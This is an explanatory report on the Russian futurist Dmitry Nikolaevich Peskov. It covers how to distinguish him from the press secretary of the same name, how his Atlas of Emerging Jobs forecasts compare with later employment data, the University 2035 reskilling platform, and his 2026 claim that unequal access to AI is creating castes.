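# Dmitry Peskov on artificial intelligence, disappearing jobs and the role of people

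## Which Dmitry Peskov is this, and what has been his role?

Dmitry Nikolaevich Peskov (born 1975) is a Russian technology official and futurist. He is President Vladimir Putin's special representative for digital and technological development and runs the National Technology Initiative Platform, the organisation behind a state programme for creating new technology markets. Since the 2010s he has forecast that automation will eliminate many occupations and that people will have to keep learning new ones. The Atlas of Emerging Jobs, a Russian career guide first published in 2014, grew out of this forecasting. In 2026 he warned that access to artificial intelligence is dividing people into castes.

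The futurist shares his first name and surname with a much better-known official, Dmitry Sergeyevich Peskov (born 1967), who has been Putin's press secretary since 2012 and also talks about AI. Russian headlines often give only a surname, so anyone collecting the futurist's views first has to work out which Peskov each headline refers to.

### One name, two officials

The press secretary is on the president's staff. Putin appointed him both press secretary and a deputy chief of staff in May 2024, according to the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin signed executive orders appointing the Presidential Executive Office* (2024). Journalists ask him whatever they would ask the president, and in 2026 that included questions about AI.

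On 12 February 2026 the state news agency TASS reported an interview in which Peskov said that AI "will never replace humans". He argued that a machine can have intelligence, but consciousness can only be living. He compared present worries about AI to the uprisings against the first machines in England, and expected people to come to consider AI useful, as they now do machines.

Someone could attribute this quotation to the futurist, because the name matches and the subject fits. That mistake would make him appear to have suddenly softened his view in early 2026, since he has forecast for years that machines will take over a large number of occupations. A person can hold both opinions, because machines can take over an occupation without replacing human beings, but few readers would stop to make that distinction.

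TASS prevented confusion between the two Peskovs by calling its speaker the presidential spokesman, but headlines that give only the surname can make them look like the same man. On 17 July 2026 the state broadcaster's news site published Vesti's *Песков рассказал о роли человека в новой реальности ИИ*, or "Peskov spoke about the role of the person in the new reality of AI". This was the futurist, and the article gives both his offices. On 28 October the same site, in the same Hi-tech section, published Kashevarova (2026), *Песков заявил, что технологии не заменят человеческого отношения*, or "Peskov said that technologies will not replace human relations". This was the press secretary, answering a question about the future of Russia's human rights ombudsmen.

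The topic of a statement does not reliably show which Peskov made it either, because the press secretary also talks about technology. RIA Novosti's *Технологическая революция наложит свой отпечаток на мир, заявил Песков* (2026) reports that he spoke in June about a technological revolution that will leave its mark on world development, which sounds very like the futurist's theme. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026) reports that he warned in October that some countries are moving towards militarising AI, and added that the technology does a lot of good and Russia should not give it up.

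The clearest example of how the two men can be confused dates from 27 July 2026. The business daily Vedomosti, in *Песков* (2026), ran a headline attributing to "Peskov" a remark that Russia's information technologies must be sovereign. RIA Novosti's *Информационные технологии должны быть суверенными, заявил Песков* (2026) reported the same remark that day and identified the speaker as the press secretary, although the subject would suggest the special representative for digital development.

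It is therefore sensible to credit a statement to the futurist only when the source gives his title or office. His patronymic, a middle name formed from his father's first name, is a useful second check. St Petersburg Polytechnic University's *Политех посетил специальный представитель президента РФ по вопросам цифрового и технологического развития* gives both in describing a visit where staff showed "Dmitry Nikolaevich" their work on drones. His title alone is enough, as on WorldSkills' conference speaker page, *Dmitry Peskov*.

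On 21 August 2026 Vedomosti, again under the heading *Песков* (2026), published a remark that the new generation should learn to "tame" AI instead of surrendering to it, and use it to create fundamentally new things. The speaker could well be the futurist, who said something similar about education in July. But the headline and summary give only a surname, and the remark's placement in the newspaper's technology section is weak evidence, since Vesti puts both men under Hi-tech. This report therefore does not attribute the remark to him unless a source that gives the speaker's title confirms it.

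### From political science to the president's representative

The futurist trained in politics. According to *Dmitry PESKOV* (2016), a speaker's biography from the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China, he graduated from Voronezh State University in 1998, specialising in political youth movements. A year later he took a master's degree from the political science faculty of the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences and the University of Manchester. From 2000 he worked at MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, where he ran strategic development, led the Center for Internet Policy and was a director of innovations. He also founded Metaver, an organisation that developed new formats of education along the lines of venture business, and in 2009 became head of strategic research at the All-Russian Exhibition Centre.

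Peskov has long practical experience of how universities and public bodies respond to new technology, which lends some weight to his claims on that subject. Nothing in his biography gives him special authority on what a particular AI system will be able to do or how many jobs it will remove. Those are questions for computer scientists and labour economists, and his claims about them need the same evidence as anyone else's.

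In 2011 he became director of the "Young Professionals" division of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives (ASI, not to be confused with artificial superintelligence), a non-profit body that the Russian government founded that year. By 2016, according to the Boao Forum, he was on the boards of the airline Aeroflot and of Russian Venture Company, a state-owned technology investor. He also belonged to the union that ran WorldSkills Russia, the national branch of an international movement for vocational skills competitions, and headed a working group on good practice in developing qualifications on the president's national council for professional qualifications.

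Putin made Peskov special representative in July 2018. Peskov kept his other work. In June 2023, the photographer Murad Bagandov's caption for a picture from the St Petersburg economic forum listed him as head of Young Professionals at ASI, general director of the NTI Platform, and special representative (Bagandov, 2023).

Vesti's article of 17 July describes Peskov as special representative and general director of the NTI Platform. He presumably still holds both posts at the end of 2026, though the article is too early to confirm this. It is less certain that he still holds the ASI post. Vesti does not mention it, which may mean that he has left or only that the journalist chose the two most prestigious titles.

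### What ASI and the NTI do

ASI promotes business, social and training projects. It tries to remove regulatory and administrative obstacles, and it connects project leaders with the authorities and funders they need. The agency is not a ministry and cannot make law, but it has much more influence than its legal form suggests because Putin chairs its supervisory board.

The National Technology Initiative (NTI) is a state programme with a more speculative aim. *Andrey Nikitin*, the World Economic Forum's profile of ASI's former head, describes the NTI as "a set of measures to create fundamentally new markets", with ASI as its coordinator. The profile also credits the agency with work on the future workforce, including the national WorldSkills programme. ASI therefore worked on both technology markets and training for the jobs in them, and Peskov was involved in both.

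Both bodies were still active in the second half of 2026. On 28 August Putin called for wide everyday use of NTI technologies, and mentioned the safety of infrastructure, work in remote territories and plans for space (RT, *Путин призвал шире внедрять решения НТИ в повседневную жизнь*, 2026). He also asked ASI to devise further incentives for businesses to invest in social projects.

A programme for markets that do not exist yet has to start with a view of which markets are coming. Foresight is a way to form that view through structured group work, in which experts map possible futures to guide present decisions. They list the trends they expect in their field, work out what those trends would make possible or obsolete, and then work back to what should be taught, what should be funded and which rules should change now. Peskov and Pavel Luksha co-authored a workshop version called Rapid Foresight.

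Foresight differs from prediction because a foresight group usually hopes to influence what happens, while a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has no influence on the rain. If the group concludes that an occupation will vanish, and colleges stop teaching it, the group will have helped cause the later shortage of young people in that occupation. A warning may also prompt people to prevent what it describes. It is still worth counting the hits and misses later, but neither is clean evidence of how well the experts understood the labour market.

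### What a special representative can decide

The holder of this title speaks for the president on a subject, but other officials generally control the budgets and regulations, so the role is less powerful than it sounds.

The division of labour was clear on the day Peskov was appointed. The Ministry of Digital Development, then under Konstantin Noskov, kept the main state programme in the field, Digital Economy, and the government had recently created a separate post of deputy prime minister for digitalisation, according to TASS's *Putin's new digital development envoy assures Russia not planning to restrict Internet*. Peskov told the agency that Russia would take no major prohibitive steps on the internet in the near future, but he qualified this with "as far as I know", which suggests that he had no authority over internet regulation.

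The president creates such roles by executive order and combines them freely with other jobs. In May 2024 he named Sergei Ivanov special representative for environmental protection, ecology and transport. He also appointed Igor Levitin as an adviser, with a separate order giving him the duties of a special representative for international sports cooperation. The only Dmitry Peskov in the Kremlin's announcement is the press secretary, but Vesti was still giving the futurist his title two years later. When Putin made Kirill Dmitriev envoy for investment and economic cooperation in February 2025, Dmitriev stayed on as chief executive of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, TASS reported. The futurist similarly heads an organisation alongside his post, and most of what he can do directly he does through it.

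In February 2026 Putin set up a separate presidential commission to coordinate the work of federal agencies, regional governments and the central bank on AI, and to analyse the technology's risks. Its co-chairs were Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The futurist is not among the eight other members Meduza named, but the list was partial, so he may still sit on the commission. Grigorenko and Oreshkin also chaired its second meeting, as the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) shows. In late November Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko replaced Grigorenko as co-chair, according to Balakirev's *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко* (2026).

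So the futurist is speaking as a well-placed commentator when he discusses who should have access to advanced AI models or what the United States and China are doing. He may know what ministers are thinking, but his statements do not commit them to anything.

Peskov has helped to run programmes on skills and new technology markets, as well as commenting on them. He ran the division of ASI that dealt with young professionals, helped to shape national work on qualifications, and now heads the NTI's organisation. His seat at Russian Venture Company gave him a share in overseeing a state investor, but not the power to hand out its money himself. The case for these programmes depends on forecasts of the kind he makes. If old occupations are about to disappear, a country needs new qualifications, and if new markets are about to open, it needs something like the NTI.

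This gives him an interest in the forecasts but does not make them wrong. People who run training programmes see things that outside analysts miss, and he may well have taken the jobs because he already believed the forecasts. But his own programmes cannot independently confirm his views. If ASI trains people for an occupation on one of his lists, that shows what ASI believed, and whether employers later hire for that occupation would be better evidence.

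### Which words are his own

The futurist's public record consists mainly of interviews, talks, forewords and news agencies' reports of speeches. Some of these reflect his thinking more closely than others. An interview with full answers gives his reasoning and his conclusions. A foreword is also his own, but it is likely to make the strongest case for the publication it introduces. Agency reports are the least complete, because a journalist picks a few sentences from a long discussion and summarises the rest.

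Vesti's July article quotes Peskov's sentence about American and Chinese restrictions on AI models directly, but the journalist paraphrases his remarks that education should raise creators and not operators of technology. The paraphrase is usable evidence of his general position, but not of his exact wording.

The Atlas of Emerging Jobs is the collective work of a group of experts, so its list of declining occupations shows what the project forecast and is only indirect evidence of what Peskov himself expected. An individual member may have argued for a later date, or doubted an entry and let it pass. If Peskov repeats one of the forecasts in an interview, under his own name and title, he adopts it as his own. If a forecast he never repeated turns out wrong, that counts against the method he helped to design more than against his personal judgement.

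## Which jobs did his Atlas say would disappear, and what happened to them?

The Atlas of Emerging Jobs lists 57 "retired professions", including accountants, pharmacists, couriers and freight train drivers. Nearly all of these jobs still exist. Some predictions had dates, and most of the dates that have passed were wrong, either because the technology came late or because it came and the job survived. The list looks more accurate for work that consists of handling text, although generative AI reached that work by a different route than the Atlas team described.

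The individual entries in the Atlas of Emerging Jobs are unsigned. Its website lists Peskov as the project's "visionary-in-chief", Pavel Luksha as "inspirer and architect", Ekaterina Luksha as coordinator, Denis Korichin as chief jobs futurologist, Dmitry Sudakov as senior expert and Daria Varlamova as editor-in-chief.

### How the team got from trends to occupations

The Atlas grew out of a study called Competences 2030. According to *Case of Russian-Skills-2030 Foresight* (Luksha and Lyavina, 2014), ASI and the Ministry of Education and Science launched parallel projects in 2011, and a team at the Moscow School of Management Skolkovo carried out both. The work centered on a series of Rapid Foresight workshops, each covering one industry.

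Each workshop brought together employers, researchers, professional associations and regulators. The organisers found it useful if a quarter to a third of the participants were outsiders, such as suppliers, customers and students. The group first named 12 to 15 trends and new ways of organising work, then 15 to 20 new kinds of equipment or production process, and placed them in three periods: 2012 to 2015, 2015 to 2020, and 2020 to 2030. It then discussed which products and threats would follow, and how they would change the tasks people do. Finally, it sorted those tasks into ones workers could still do with existing skills, ones that would no longer need doing, and new ones that called for new skills. A group working on freight rail, for example, might start from better sensors, move to an automatic driving system, and conclude that driving a train was an obsolete task and that supervising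 several trains from a control room was a new one.

This procedure produces a list of obsolete tasks. As Luksha and Lyavina describe it, it has no step for estimating how many workers an employer would still need, what the machines would cost or whether the law would allow them. Participants therefore had to use their own judgement to decide whether an obsolete task meant that an occupation would disappear. The organisers also looked for employers that appeared in industry rankings, and for smaller firms that either ranked among the most innovative or had support from development agencies. Such companies probably know more about what technology can do than about how quickly an ordinary pharmacy or railway depot will buy it.

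It is unclear how many experts took part. An undated handout from School No. 54 in Tomsk says more than 4,000, while *Atlas of Emerging Jobs 3.0* (ed. Sudakov and Varlamova, 2021) says only "thousands".

### Three editions and a cautious foreword

The first edition, credited to Korichin, the two Lukshas and Peskov, appeared in 2014. The second covered more industries and added invented diaries and chats by future specialists. Skolkovo's *The Atlas of Emerging Jobs* (2015) is its English version. Both editions were mainly for people working in education.

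The third edition, *Атлас новых профессий 3.0* (2020), was for teenagers and their parents. It covers 27 industries and more than 300 new occupations, and includes stories about Nika, a girl who finds herself in the year 2035. An English translation followed a year later.

Peskov signed the opening foreword. Robert Urazov of WorldSkills Russia wrote another, as did executives from the telecoms company MTS and the internet company Mail.ru Group. In his, Peskov thought it unlikely that even one forecast would come true completely. He considered this a good thing, because families should learn to live with uncertainty instead of guessing the right profession. He named no occupation that would vanish. He also praised the Atlas for remaining a public initiative and not becoming a state instrument, though its listed supporters include ASI and the NTI Platform.

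### What is on the list

The list of disappearing jobs has grown. Luksha and Lyavina mention a guide that the team planned to publish in 2013, covering 30 jobs that would disappear within 15 years, or by about 2028. MojPosao, a Croatian job site, also reported 30 vanishing occupations, alongside 100 new ones. The current list, on the Atlas of Emerging Jobs' *Profession-Retired* page, has 53 entries covering 57 occupations, since four entries cover two each.

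Most entries give one of three reasons:

- Software takes over routine work with information. This covers accountants, credit managers, secretaries, proofreaders and call centre operators.
- Online services remove the intermediary. Travel agents, estate agents, notaries, bank clerks and pharmacists are here.
- Machines replace physical work or a human presence. The examples include miners, couriers, sewing machinists, security guards and waiters.

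Some of these "retirements" are changes of title. The team expected Big Data specialists to replace statisticians, and operators of drilling robots to replace drillers. A statistician who learns new software and gets a new job title has not obviously lost an occupation. Other entries predict that a few jobs will survive at the expensive end of the market, with travel agents serving rich clients and waiters working in expensive restaurants. These predictions would be hard to disprove because the entries do not specify how few jobs should remain.

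### The predictions with dates

The page has no date, so predictions for "the next five to seven years" have no exact starting point. The text must have been written before 2017, because it refers to that year as in the future. The table counts from 2014, but the failed predictions would still be wrong if it counted from 2016.

| Occupation | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionist | Speech-to-text software in use everywhere by 2017 | Right direction, several years too early |
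| Ticket inspector | Most people paying with electronic cards by the late 2010s | Roughly right about the cards, but the job survives |
| Watchman | Gone from large Russian cities in five to seven years | Wrong |
| Pharmacist | Very little need after 2020 | Wrong |
| Parking valet | AI controlling 80% of new cars after 2020 | Wrong, if "control" means driving |
| Freight train driver | Autopilot an industry standard after 2020 | Too early |
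| Bank clerk | Serving only clients who fail to adapt, within 10 to 15 years | Still open, and plausible |
| Diagnostician | Obsolete across Russia before 2030 | Still open, and unlikely |

These verdicts depend on whether the occupation plainly survives, not on worker counts, which are hard to obtain. The labour economist Rostislav Kapelyushnikov (2026), in *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* ("Risks of AI adoption for employment in Russia"), notes that independent researchers have not had access since the early 2020s to the most detailed occupational data from Rosstat, the state statistics service.

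The Atlas was most clearly wrong about pharmacists. It predicted that the occupation would disappear because customers would choose medicines online and have them delivered. Russia did legalise online sales of non-prescription medicines in 2020, but only licensed pharmacies may make these sales, and pharmacies employ pharmacists. The occupation has survived even though customers no longer have to visit a shop for these medicines.

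Watchmen still sit at the entrances of schools, offices and apartment blocks in Moscow and other large cities. The team was right that electronic locks and cameras would spread. It seems to have assumed that a building with a camera would not need a person at the door, but many owners pay for both.

Automatic driving systems help run Russian freight trains, but a driver stays in the cab. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto has run fully driverless ore trains since the late 2010s. They run on a private line through a nearly empty region, so they offer little evidence of when a national network with level crossings and passenger traffic could do the same. The prediction was wrong about the timing, but automation may still replace freight train drivers eventually.

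The prediction about cars was much less accurate. Most new cars still need a driver. Many can park themselves or stay in lane, but calling that control by AI is generous, and the prediction would then no longer imply that anyone loses a job. Kapelyushnikov found that drivers and operators of mobile machinery were about 10% of all Russian workers in 2019, the largest of the 39 groups he examined. The Tomsk handout, which describes an early edition, lists taxi drivers as disappearing after 2020, but they are not on the current list.

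The Atlas's deadline for diagnosticians is still three years away. The team based this prediction partly on IBM's Watson system, which it described as several times more accurate than an experienced doctor at detecting diseases such as cancer. Watson did not live up to this description, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Later AI is far better at reading scans and weighing symptoms, so the underlying idea has held up better than the example. But the speciality will be obsolete across Russia before 2030 only if clinics stop needing these doctors almost at once. The team also suggested that doctors who qualified in the following five to ten years would be enough to meet demand until the speciality disappeared, so a medical school that believed this would have stopped training diagnosticians by about 2024.

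The team expected drones to replace couriers. The entry has no deadline, but so far it is wrong about the direction of change, which is worse than being early. Online shopping and food delivery have created a great deal of work for couriers in Russian cities. Online shopping was also supposed to eliminate shop-based intermediaries, and a method that considers one occupation at a time will easily miss that the same trend can increase demand for another occupation on the list.

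According to MojPosao, the Skolkovo team said that demand for occupations after 2020 depended on technological progress in a world without world wars, global cataclysms or deliberate attempts to slow technology. The pandemic arguably broke that condition, which could excuse many of the failed forecasts. The condition is reasonable, but it cannot explain the failed forecast about pharmacists, since the pandemic encouraged people to buy things online.

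### Copywriters, translators, analysts and programmers

Judging the entries on writing and analysis by the same standard would be unfair, because most of them lack dates and the decisive technology arrived only in the 2020s. The copywriter entry describes programs that produce "medium-quality texts" from large databases "by using standard syntactic structures". Slides from Tambov State University, filed under 2016–2017, contain the same passage in Russian, so it predates the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

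The entry was wrong about its own time, since programs of the mid-2010s could fill in templates for company results or football scores but could not write competently on whatever subject they were given. Today's language models can, and they learned to do so from vast amounts of text instead of following fixed sentence patterns. The team was right that writing would be automated, but it expected this too early and by the wrong method. The prediction still deserves some credit, because many people in 2014 assumed that writing would be among the last things to automate.

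The Atlas's prediction that human translators would keep only highly complicated and literary work has held up best. Machine translation now handles most ordinary text well, and the work left for people increasingly seems to fit that description. The prediction that AI would "eventually" replace analytical services is vaguer, and "analyst" covers too many jobs for anyone to score it.

The third edition predicts the loss of creative work less firmly than the list does. Sudakov and Varlamova wrote that algorithms could not yet replace an artist and perhaps never would, and they recommended creativity as a way to stay employed. They also included a "creative neural network curator" among the new media jobs. So the project told young people both that software would displace copywriters and that creative work was comparatively safe.

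The list includes system administrators but not programmers. That is its most conspicuous omission, because AI agents now write, test and correct whole programs, often with little human help. Kapelyushnikov classifies about 90% of Russia's information technology specialists as highly exposed to AI. The third edition warned that a student hoping to become "even a programmer" was preparing for today's economy and not tomorrow's, and it also advised everyone to learn basic programming. Neither remark was a forecast that machines would do most of the coding.

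### Does an automated task mean a lost occupation?

An occupation disappears only if software can do its main task, employers find the software cheaper and reliable enough, and the law permits its use. The time saved also has to lead to fewer workers instead of more output, and the leftover tasks have to be small enough to drop or hand to somebody else. The Atlas entries usually establish that software can do the main task, then conclude that the job will disappear without examining the other conditions. The notary entry does mention the law, but only to say that the job might survive because of "obsolete legal norms". Someone choosing a career could still take a job that survives for that reason.

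Kapelyushnikov's study is the most careful attempt to separate tasks from occupations in Russia. He used scores that researchers had prepared for the International Labour Organization from a Polish catalogue of about 30,000 tasks in 2,500 occupations. More than 1,600 workers rated how far AI could do their tasks, experts answered the same questions, and two AI models helped reconcile the answers. Each occupation's score runs from 0 (only people can do the work) to 1 (AI can do all of it). Kapelyushnikov then matched these scores to the occupations in Rosstat's 2019 labour force survey.

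Russia's average exposure was 0.30, which he reads loosely as meaning that AI could do about a third of work tasks. About 12% of jobs had high exposure, 31% had at least some significant exposure, and roughly half had none. Fewer than 1% fell into the highest category, the only one where he considers full automation a realistic threat. Clerical workers were by far the most exposed group, averaging 0.53, and three quarters of them had high exposure, but they made up less than 3% of the workforce. He concluded that AI would rearrange tasks within occupations much more than it would eliminate occupations, and called fears of mass technological unemployment groundless alarmism.

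His comparison of 2019 with 2025 is also the nearest thing to an outcome for the Atlas list:

| Group of occupations | Share of employment, 2019 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Higher-level professionals | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Mid-level specialists | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unskilled workers | 7.8% | 6.6% |

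The Atlas team expected secretaries, bank tellers, call centre staff and postal workers to decline, but the share of the clerical group, which includes all of them, rose by about a quarter. Farm and manual work shrank, as the team predicted, though according to the agricultural entry this had been happening for decades. The groups are broad, so the number of bank tellers could have fallen while the number of other clerks grew. Even so, the figures don't show a decline in office work as a whole since 2014.

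Kapelyushnikov's conclusion is stronger than his evidence in two respects. First, the scores measure exposure to generative AI, so miners and concrete workers appear almost completely protected, but this doesn't test the Atlas team's argument that robots could replace them. Second, the scores reflect what AI could do when the raters made them. He concedes that further progress could make the effects much more dramatic, and AI has since advanced quickly, particularly in programming. He also calculates that the changing mix of occupations raised the national average score to 0.34 by 2025. Applying his own group averages to the 2025 shares gives about 0.30, so the real increase may be negligible unless there were large shifts within the groups.

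The third edition describes job loss as more gradual than the list does. Sudakov and Varlamova drew on the American economist David Autor, who found that employment grew in simple low-paid work and in complex work but shrank in mid-level routine work. They acknowledged that occupations rarely change quickly, because technology spreads unevenly and governments want social stability. But they also repeated a Boston Consulting Group figure in two different forms, saying in one place that more than 9 million Russians could be unemployed by 2025 and in another that big businesses were ready to make about 9 million people redundant within seven years.

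The first version failed badly. Russian unemployment in 2025 was only a little above 2%, or fewer than 2 million people. The second is harder to check, because people who lose one job may quickly find another. Low unemployment is also a poor measure of automation's effects, since the war has taken many men out of the civilian workforce. The shortage of workers is likely to continue. In a presentation at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Prokopov (2024) expected the population aged 15 to 64 to fall by 6 million by 2030. The shortage gives employers a strong reason to automate and makes it easier for displaced workers to find other work.

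### Is it fair to score a career guide?

The best defence of the Atlas is that it was meant to show teenagers there was more to work than law, economics and management, and to get them used to the idea of changing occupation. It was never meant to be a statistical forecast. Sudakov and Varlamova complained that people mistook it for an official register of future careers, and called a literal reading wrong. HSE (2020), slides from the Higher School of Economics, also separates the Atlas's foresight from methods that count job advertisements or extrapolate employment trends. The Atlas can be a useful way to start a conversation even if half its entries are wrong.

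This works better for the invented occupations than for the ones the Atlas said would disappear. A teenager who reads about space geologists can enjoy the idea and study ordinary geology, but one who reads that there will be very little need for pharmacists after 2020 has a reason not to become a pharmacist. The team gave years and percentages, when it could have written that parts of the job would move online. Such figures make a prediction more persuasive, and it is fair to check them.

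Peskov and Boris Dobrodeev, then head of Mail.ru Group, also disagreed about this in their forewords to the third edition. Dobrodeev called the Atlas a map for people who know exactly where to run. Peskov told readers not to take their choices too seriously and to think about how easily they could change profession. His advice fits what happened better, but it appeared six years after the first edition. By then, the date by which the Atlas said transcriptionists would disappear had passed, and the date for pharmacists had arrived.

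## What does he say AI leaves for people to do, and has his view changed?

In July 2026, Peskov argued that people should keep making decisions and taking responsibility for them, and should use AI to become more capable. He also warned that the world is dividing into castes according to who has access to AI models and who can command them. He was already worried about AI's effect on people's thinking in 2020, so his move away from listing vanishing jobs looks mostly like a change of emphasis. His view of AI's power has probably changed more. In 2020 he did not expect it to rival human beings for at least 70 years.

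### His statements in order

| Date and place | What he said | Number or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2018, Yekaterinburg | The state may make lifelong training a national policy | "Several years" |
| 2019, EdCrunch education conference | Universities must go digital, recruit abroad and teach more courses outside their main degrees | 5 to 10 years |
| 4 March 2020, St Petersburg | The state invests in organisations and neglects people | A new framework for technology policy by 2025 |
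| 2020, foreword to the third Atlas | Families should learn to live with uncertainty | None |
| 2020, University 2035's annual report | No single model of education will suit everyone | The 21st century |
| 8 December 2020, to reporters | AI cannot be creative, but people may sink to its level | No rivalry with humans for 70 to 100 years |
| 17 July 2026, Moscow | Access to AI and skill in commanding it are creating castes | None |

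The table has no entry from his years at ASI before he became special representative in July 2018. The first Atlas dates from that time but was a group's work. The table also has no entry between December 2020 and July 2026, when ChatGPT appeared and generative AI spread through offices and schools. He probably spoke about these changes at the time. The statements therefore show that his position changed between 2020 and 2026, but not when or why.

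### Why people should keep retraining

In 2018 his reason for lifelong training was that the economy would need new skills. Interfax's *Russia may introduce system of life-long training in several years* reports that he told journalists in Yekaterinburg that Russia was starting projects worth 28 trillion roubles, which would obviously require newly qualified people. He called the existing approach to lifelong learning fragmentary and said the state was still testing options, from skills competitions such as WorldSkills to a free second degree taken online. On this account, a skill can lose its value because employers' needs change, even if no machine can do the old job.

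In December 2020 he described another way people lose skills, according to TASS's *AI unlikely to match human intellect within next 70 years* (2020). He was less afraid of a "smart" AI defeating people than of people degrading to the level of a "dumb" one. He said young chess players used to train their imagination by learning from books and from each other, but now they mostly play against programs and learn to think like them. Similarly, drivers follow a navigation service instead of working out the route.

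The navigation example is better than the chess one, since a driver who never plans a route gets no practice at it. Chess players who train with computers have generally become stronger, and some have picked up ideas that older books dismissed. Retraining is a doubtful remedy for this kind of lost skill, because someone who lets software do the thinking in one job can do the same in the training course for the next one.

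None of these statements includes an estimate of how long a skill lasts. Anyone planning a retraining system would need one to decide how much training a skill justifies, which could range from a short course at most for a skill that lasts two years to a second degree for one that lasts fifteen.

He was clearer about where public money should go. St Petersburg Polytechnic reported that in his March 2020 lecture he complained that the instruments of Russian technology policy were all aimed at companies and did nothing to support human capital. He asked whether the engineer or the company mattered more in an engineering start-up, and said the state was investing in "organisational machines" and not in people. Together with the free second degree, this amounts to a case for the state to fund learners directly. He did not say what employers should contribute, although they would benefit from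 the new skills.

Peskov told the 2019 EdCrunch conference that universities would have to change to survive. HED's *Dmitry Peskov names key trends for Russian universities for 5-10 years* describes two scenarios. In the "cannibalistic" one, a few leading universities build online platforms and weaken the regional ones. In the other, universities use digital tools themselves, attract foreign students and become centres of supplementary education, the Russian term for courses outside the main degrees. His deadline falls between 2024 and 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

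### What University 2035 did

ASI set up University 2035, also written "20.35", to put much of this into practice. ASI's supervisory board made the decision in July 2017, and ASI registered the university that November. Peskov chaired the university's own supervisory board, and his Atlas colleague Pavel Luksha was a member, according to its 2020 annual report, *Годовой отчёт Университета 2035 за 2020 год*.

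Unlike an ordinary university, it ran an online platform that gathered courses from other institutions and recommended them to each user. It also administered government training programmes. The platform was meant partly for professionals whose skills were becoming outdated, and was supposed to take account of their experience and find them an efficient route into a new kind of work.

Nina Yanykina, then its rector, explained the method in undated slides, *Зачем человеку будущего в его развитии - искусственный интеллект* ("Why people of the future need AI for their development"). The platform collected a "digital footprint", a record of what people did and wrote during training, and AI used it to suggest their next steps. One AI adviser used a person's past activities, a second used their character, and a third used the role they wanted. Yanykina compared the third to something that shows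 the best road to a destination, whoever is travelling.

This closely resembles the navigation service Peskov complained about. A chatbot even helped users set their goals. Yanykina reported that between 38% and 66% of users followed the AI's recommendations, while only 11% said they did. Perhaps the AI often suggested what people would have chosen anyway, which would be harmless. But if they were following it without noticing, an organisation Peskov chaired was encouraging the habit he warned about.

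The platform had 450,000 users in 2020 and more than 700,000 in 2021. By the end of 2024 it had over 1.7 million, according to *Университет 2035*, a presentation by Vadim Medvedev (2025), a later rector. These totals are weak evidence of reskilling, because a user may only have created a profile.

Completed courses are a better measure. In 2020, 39,117 people from 48 regions received certificates for finishing free training in digital skills. In 2021, the state paid half the price under the main scheme. University 2035's *Годовой отчет 2021* reports that more than 25,700 people started courses that year and more than 6,200 finished. Many of the rest may still have been studying in December, so the difference is not a dropout rate.

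The state also paid for nearly everything else. University 2035 spent about 2.5 billion roubles in 2021, roughly 98% of it from government subsidies. It had planned to earn 350 million roubles commercially but earned only 26 million. A public education body does not have to make money, but the shortfall is a poor sign if employers were supposed to find the service valuable enough to buy.

As his main result, Medvedev reported that more than 400,000 adults and children completed state-supported training between 2017 and 2024. He also reported that 254,308 school pupils and college students finished programming courses from 2022 to 2024 under the Code of the Future project. If the larger total includes them, as "adults and children" suggests, well over half of the people trained were probably teenagers and students learning a first skill rather than reskilling. Their training may still be a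 good use of public money.

About 76% of the Code of the Future participants took the starter level and only 2% took the advanced one. AI now does beginner-level programming very well, so some of these pupils may have learned a skill just as employers stopped paying for it. Peskov could say this proves the need to keep learning, but it also shows how hard it is for a government to choose the right course several years ahead. The project is adding AI and robotics, and plans to train another 400,000 pupils and students by 2030.

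Medvedev reported that 90.3% of participants in a 2023 survey were satisfied with the programmes. He did not say how many adults moved into a new occupation or what they earned afterwards. Without such figures and a comparison with similar people who did not take the courses, nobody can tell whether University 2035 achieved its main purpose.

The skills University 2035 taught also followed the state's priorities, two of which had little to do with AI making old jobs obsolete. The theme of its *Годовой отчет 2022* was "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The following year it launched courses on drones, and its *Годовой отчет 2023* includes a plan to raise the number of universities with drone programmes from 10 to 70 by 2030.

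### The argument about castes

Peskov made his July 2026 argument at the National Centre "Russia" in Moscow, during expert meetings for the Open Dialogue, an annual event that Putin established. Gureeva's *На Летних экспертных встречах в НЦ "Россия" обсудили влияние ИИ на будущее мира* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that one part of the programme covered the role of people in the new reality of AI.

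He began by claiming that the world is dividing by access to AI models and by the ability to command them. He then said that the American and Chinese governments are in effect investing in a "new caste system" by starting to restrict access to frontier models. As a remedy, he proposed education that helps people keep their agency (*subektnost* in Russian), the capacity to set goals, make decisions and answer for them. He said society should use AI to increase human potential, not to simplify thinking, so that the technology strengthens people instead of replacing them.

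The two reports give the sentence about castes in almost the same words but differ on education. According to Vesti, he said education should raise a generation of creators rather than train operators of technology. In Gureeva's version, which doesn't use the word "creators", it should train "not so much" operators as people who can make decisions independently. Both are paraphrases, and Gureeva's is easier to defend because a country will still need many competent operators.

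### Does access or skill matter more?

This depends on whether one compares countries or people. If two clerks in the same office in Tomsk have the same AI model and one gets much more out of it, no decision in Washington or Beijing explains the difference. But if a Russian laboratory cannot use a model that an American competitor uses every day, its staff's skill may not make up for it. Peskov explains the castes mainly in terms of countries, but his remedy of better schools is aimed at individuals, so it would help the clerk who gets less out of the model but would not give the laboratory access to the one it lacks.

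Openly available models weaken his argument about access. Once a developer publishes the files needed to run a model, people elsewhere can keep using their copies whatever a government later decides. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so it is odd to treat China simply as a country that locks others out. Open models trail the best closed ones, and running a large one takes expensive hardware. Restrictions may therefore still keep some people from the best models, while access to the rest depends more on price. Peskov does not mention price in either report.

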